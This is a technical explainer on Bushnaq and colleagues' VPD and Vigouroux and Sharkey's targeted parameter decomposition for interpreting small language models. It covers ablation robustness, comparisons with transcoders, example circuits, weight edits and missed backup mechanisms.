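SPD's penalty does not favor separating the two mechanisms, because an input that needs either one uses one subcomponent whether they are merged or separate. VPD adds a penalty of about s log₂(1 + s) for each subcomponent, where s is the number of tokens in a batch on which the subcomponent is important. A merged subcomponent that is important on 200 tokens adds 1,530. Two separate ones, important on 100 tokens each, add 1,332 together, so splitting lowers the penalty. But if both mechanisms were needed on all 200 tokens, splitting would double the penalty, and VPD would tend to leave them merged.

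Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with 38,912 subcomponents available across 24 matrices, and it used 9,972 of them. An average token needs 205 of these, or about 2%.

### How much of the model the subcomponents recover

A small rise in a language model's loss is hard to interpret, so Bushnaq and colleagues convert it into pretraining compute recovered. They look up the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss as the decomposed model, and report how much of the total training computation it had used by then. A score of 10% means that the decomposed model predicts text as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training. All the results for the decomposed model leave out the remainder component:

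| What the experimenters keep | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus a random fraction of each of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
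| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Measuring loss in terms of training compute makes small differences look large, because late in training a model needs a lot of compute for a tiny improvement. Dropping the remainder raises the loss by 0.01, but this counts as losing 18% of the compute. Under random partial ablation, the loss rises by 0.13, so the probability of the correct token falls by about 12% on average. With only the important subcomponents, that probability falls by about 21%.

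Removing the parts that VPD labels unimportant lowers the score from 82% to 27%, and then to 12%, so the model uses some of them. Random ablation does less damage than complete removal because it leaves these parts at half strength on average. The average loss can't show whether they matter slightly on most tokens or a great deal on a few. The second would be worse for anyone relying on the explanation of a particular prediction.

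These scores would be easy to raise. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a decomposition trained specifically to match the model with only its important parts switched on can do so almost perfectly. They avoided this because such a decomposition can match the model through shortcuts, as happened in GPT-2. For comparison, they cite an SAE with 16 million directions that recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaces far more of its model at once, but the two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison is very rough.

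### How much robustness to demand

Searching for harmful ablations gives less favourable results. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant components moves the output much further from the original than uniform guessing would.

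Bushnaq and colleagues want some robustness because it lets them combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one text, and another set does so for a second text. If switching on components that a text doesn't need leaves its output unchanged, then switching on both sets should give the right output on both texts. A lookup table with a separate component for every training text would reproduce every output but fail this test, because switching on several components at once would produce the wrong output.

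They don't want complete robustness, though. According to theories of superposition, a network holds more circuits than neurons, and each idle circuit adds a little noise, which mostly cancels out across circuits. An unrestricted search could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction, as in the example of 100 subcomponents that cancel. They would rather call these circuits unimportant and accept a slightly unfaithful description that is much shorter. Their evaluation therefore makes the search use the same values of r_c for every text in a batch, so it has to find flaws that many inputs share.

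Bushnaq and colleagues have no exact threshold for how much robustness is enough. They suggest checking that ablations someone might really make, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology, don't affect how the model handles other inputs. This seems a sensible standard for editing. But the collapse after 160 steps is hard to attribute entirely to noise tuned to individual inputs, because it came from one setting applied to 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that much better is possible.

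### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders can replace a model's MLP layers. They predict a layer's output from its input through a sparse set of directions. Each direction in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to its own layer's output, while directions in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. VPD raised the loss less than either type of transcoder for a given number of active parts. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix, per MLP output, or by the total number of weights involved.

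However, VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations, which gave VPD an advantage on a test of output. When the transcoders were trained on the final output too, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, but its results depended less on how the test was run. For example, each substitute layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier substitutes. A faithful copy of each layer would do about equally well with either, but the transcoders tended to do well only in the conditions they were trained for.

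To compare readability, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activate the same part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than transcoders trained on the final output. Since VPD's parts are no easier to read than those of the best transcoders, the main evidence for VPD comes from ablating its parts.

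### Feature splitting and random seeds

Given a larger dictionary, a transcoder tends to replace a broad direction with several narrow ones, much as SAEs cut a circle into shorter arcs. VPD's ablations should discourage this. For example, a mechanism that copies a two-dimensional input unchanged could be split into 24 rank-one pieces, evenly spaced in angle, each of which copies inputs along its own direction. For an input along one of these directions, the matching piece alone gives the right output. But if the other 23 are on at half strength, they add 5.5 times the input and make the output 6.5 times as large as it should be, so these pieces can't count as unimportant on each other's inputs.

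Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents. It always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, counting only those active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used nearly all their directions, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

This is good evidence that the number of available slots doesn't determine how finely VPD divides a model. The penalties can still affect this, since Bushnaq and colleagues report that a weak frequency penalty gives fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. In the network with 50 neurons, SPD had earlier split one large part into about 100 pieces when its importance penalty was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues found that much of that splitting disappeared when they kept the multipliers from going negative, so it was largely a fault in the training procedure.

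A decomposition should also be the same when training starts from a different random seed. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, quote the result for VPD. The average cosine similarity between each subcomponent and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.48 for the output directions u and 0.51 for the input directions v. These values are too high to be explained by chance. In 768 dimensions, the width of this model's activations, the best match for a given direction among 1,000 random ones would have a cosine of about 0.12. But many subcomponents clearly differ between runs.

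Some of the differences are harmless. Many pairs of subcomponents add up to the same rank-two mechanism, as with the identity matrix in the toy model. Queries and keys can also rotate together without changing the attention scores, which depend only on their products. Ablations should limit this rotation, because a partly restored key still has to work with the new query. But Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently find that the output directions in these two matrices are less stable than the rest. Comparing whole subspaces between runs would show how much of the disagreement is real. Until then, a label on a single subcomponent may reflect one run of VPD more than the model itself.

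### One attention behaviour in several heads

Transcoders replace only MLP layers, whereas VPD decomposes attention in the same way as everything else. Ignoring the adjustment for distance between tokens, the attention score between activations x and y is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y)

A researcher can therefore remove one pair's contribution and see how the attention pattern changes. In the second layer, VPD found only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use. One of each is important on over 96% of tokens, and the two interact most strongly when the tokens are close together. Removing this pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it. By contrast, people usually attribute attention to the previous token to a single head, which most language models have.

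Only this query subcomponent had a large effect on average attention to recent tokens when ablated. This is one of the better results for VPD, because the weights predicted a specific effect in several heads and the ablation confirmed it.

### A pronoun and a bracket

To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues train a new set of importances for one prompt, keeping as few subcomponents as they can while the correct next token stays likely. They connect the survivors using gradients that measure each one's direct effect on the next. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for circuits behind this prediction in two ways, with and without the search for harmful ablations:

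| Probability of "her" | 6 subcomponents, no search | 150 subcomponents, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Only the circuit switched on | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other parts randomly ablated | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Other parts ablated to do the most harm | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two readable pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female through the last attention layer, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing the last step of the first pathway from the original model changes the top prediction to "his". On the prompt about a prince, a similar circuit carries information much less specific to men. Running the princess prompt with only that circuit gives "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is the model's default.

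The six subcomponents predict the right word better than the model does, but they leave out the parts that favour other words and the parts that hold these back. They therefore describe a way the model could produce "her", without the competition that actually takes place. The larger circuit also gives "her" too high a probability, 1 compared with the model's 0.586, because the researchers trained it to give the correct answer rather than to match the model. The researchers do not try to explain all 150 subcomponents.

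The other prompt is "< u , v", after which the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents from the MLPs of the last two layers lowers this to 0.046, and the model shifts to closing symbols of other types, such as ")". Attention in the second and third layers carries information about the bracket's type from the opening bracket. Without the third layer's attention output subcomponents, the probability of ">" falls to 0.02, while the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279.

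This example is also the best argument for choosing ablations adversarially. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015, so they are essential. In the 158-subcomponent circuit, with everything else switched off, the probability stays at about 1 when they are removed. When the other parts are instead ablated to do the most harm, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the result in the original model, which shows that switching everything else off had hidden the dependence on these subcomponents.

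### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, someone who knows what it reads should be able to change what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and ignore the same character elsewhere. They picked one and made it write the direction for the letter "o", so that every emoticon would become a surprised face:

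W′ = W − (u + α ê)vᵀ

Here ê is the direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. Subtracting uvᵀ removes the old output. The new output also has a minus sign because this subcomponent's input, v · a, is negative on emoticons.

The manual edit worked, but LoRA, a standard method that learns a small low-rank change to the weights from examples, can do better. With only 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. The result shows that a label can be accurate enough to guide an edit, at least in a favourable case.

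### Grouping subcomponents by description length

In SPD's toy models, researchers could group subcomponents into mechanisms by eye. Bushnaq and colleagues now do it with an algorithm that looks for the cheapest description of which groups the model uses. For k groups, the cost is

Σ_i s_i (log₂k + α r_i)

where s_i is the number of tokens on which at least one member of group i is important, and r_i is the number of subcomponents in it. As in APD, log₂k is the cost of naming a group and α the price of each unit of rank. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent on its own and keeps merging pairs, usually one of the few cheapest, with some randomness to avoid getting stuck. It ends with a single group, and the researchers go back to the point where merging stopped reducing the cost.

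If two subcomponents are equally common and a fraction p of one's uses coincide with the other's, merging them pays when

α < (p / (1 − p)) × (log₂k) / 2

With 10,000 groups, the limit on α is 6.6 if the two coincide half the time and 60 if they coincide 90% of the time. If they always coincide, merging is favored at any α, however different their jobs are. So this procedure, like k-means, can't separate two circuits that always coincide in the data. Finding texts that require only one of the circuits would solve this, but someone would first have to suspect that there were two.

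One group the algorithm found joins subcomponents for left angle brackets in the value matrices of two layers, both of which appear in the bracket circuit. The algorithm compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss other connections, such as those between the queries and keys of an induction circuit, which are used at different tokens. The clustering is the least tested part of the method, since Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups because they found most single subcomponents already readable.

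### Whether mechanisms add up in the weights

All these methods assume that a network's weights are a sum of parts that each implement one mechanism. Any set of weights can be written as a sum, so the substantive assumption is that subtracting one part disables its mechanism and leaves the others working. A nonlinear network may not behave this way. Suppose a neuron outputs relu(z − 1), and two parts of its weights each contribute 0.8 to z. The output is 0.6 with both parts and 0 if either or both are removed, so the parts' separate effects don't add up to their combined effect.

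VPD can handle this case by marking both parts as important whenever the neuron matters, but it then lists the right parts without explaining how they combine. Bushnaq and colleagues accept a version of this limit. Their circuits show which subcomponents influence which, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them, and the gradients used to build them can badly underestimate an influence that passes through a saturated softmax. Their early analysis suggests that subcomponents interact inside MLP neurons in simpler ways than they could have, though the researchers call this evidence far from definitive.

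One output subcomponent in the model's last attention layer seems to set the typical size of the activations. Removing it ruins the bracket prediction, while removing the layer's other output subcomponents barely weakens it. A mechanism that rescales everything else doesn't fit neatly into a description of the model as separate parts whose effects add up.

Bushnaq and colleagues defend the approach by pointing out that transcoders assume more. A transcoder replaces part of the network with a different and usually wider one, which may compute things that the original couldn't, whereas any combination of weight components is still a setting of the original network's weights. The assumption that mechanisms add can also be tested, because if it were false, no small set of parts should keep working whichever combination of the others is removed. VPD's parts hold up reasonably well under random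 ablations, but very badly when a long search selects the ablations. This could be because the assumption is partly wrong, or only because the training is still poor. A better-trained decomposition of the same model would help decide between these explanations.

### Decomposing only what some inputs use

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and many questions concern only a small part of what it does. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore developed targeted parameter decomposition, which uses two streams of text. On the target text, a few subcomponents must reproduce the output while the search ablates the remainder as harmfully as it can. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on, and a penalty discourages subcomponents from being important. Mechanisms that the target text never uses end up in the remainder and don't need to be described.

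The ordinary text matters because a narrow set of target text leaves most of each weight matrix undetermined. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model using only the lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", removing any of the resulting subcomponents badly damaged the model's predictions on other text. When they added ordinary text as a second stream, they found 248 subcomponents, some of which affected only "np" or only "pd". Removing these erased the chosen completion and left other predictions almost unchanged.

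They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, so that the subcomponents that responded to "numpy" produced the output previously produced by those for "pandas", and vice versa. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. They tried only these two pairs, but swapping is a stronger test than deletion because the decomposition was never trained to withstand swaps and the researchers predicted the exact result.

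In a larger test, they used the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed and targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The targeted decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the full one and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these stays fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tried, the divergence is 2 or more, and the model tends to repeat one word, such as "the" in English. Some subcomponents are highly specific. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it worsens the model's performance on CSS without affecting other languages.

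The choice of target also affects which subcomponents the method finds. For the numpy and pandas lines in the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 on the same text. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference to merging. Suppose two subcomponents in one matrix always act together on the target, and their inputs v · a are always 2 and 3. Together they write 2u₁ + 3u₂, which a single subcomponent could write alone. The merged subcomponent is correct on the target, but using it to predict the model's behaviour would give wrong results on text where the two mechanisms act separately.

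### Backup mechanisms that a minimal description leaves out

Like SPD, VPD looks for the fewest parts, so when two mechanisms are each sufficient, it can mark one as unimportant and leave this backup out of the explanation. The search for harmful ablations won't expose the error, because the other mechanism is always on. Someone who wanted to erase a fact would delete the mechanism in the explanation and find that the model still produced it. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that no current version of parameter decomposition solves this problem, and that the targeted version may be more affected because the backup becomes part of the remainder.

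Researchers built a toy model to test whether a decomposition can miss backup components. The model has two attention layers and copies a number between 1 and 15 from one position to another. During training, they switched each layer off 40% of the time, but never both at once, so that each learned to do the whole job. They then removed subcomponents one at a time, both from the full model and from the circuit that the decomposition had found. If removing a subcomponent damages the circuit but barely affects the full model, something outside the circuit must be compensating. Many attention subcomponents showed this pattern, so the decomposition had missed the backups.

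The same test found no clear sign of missing backups in the 12-layer model's numpy and pandas circuits, which agrees with the finding that deleting those circuits erased the completions. It gave preliminary evidence that the CSS decomposition had missed some backups. But the test works only for the small fraction of subcomponents whose removal hardly affects the full model and clearly affects the circuit, so it can reveal a backup but can't rule out others.

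A more thorough check would be to delete the circuit that a decomposition finds, decompose the damaged model on the same text, and repeat until the model can no longer do the task. This would be slow, and some mechanisms might become active only after the damage. Comparing each newly found circuit's activity in the damaged and undamaged models would help distinguish these mechanisms from backups that were already running.
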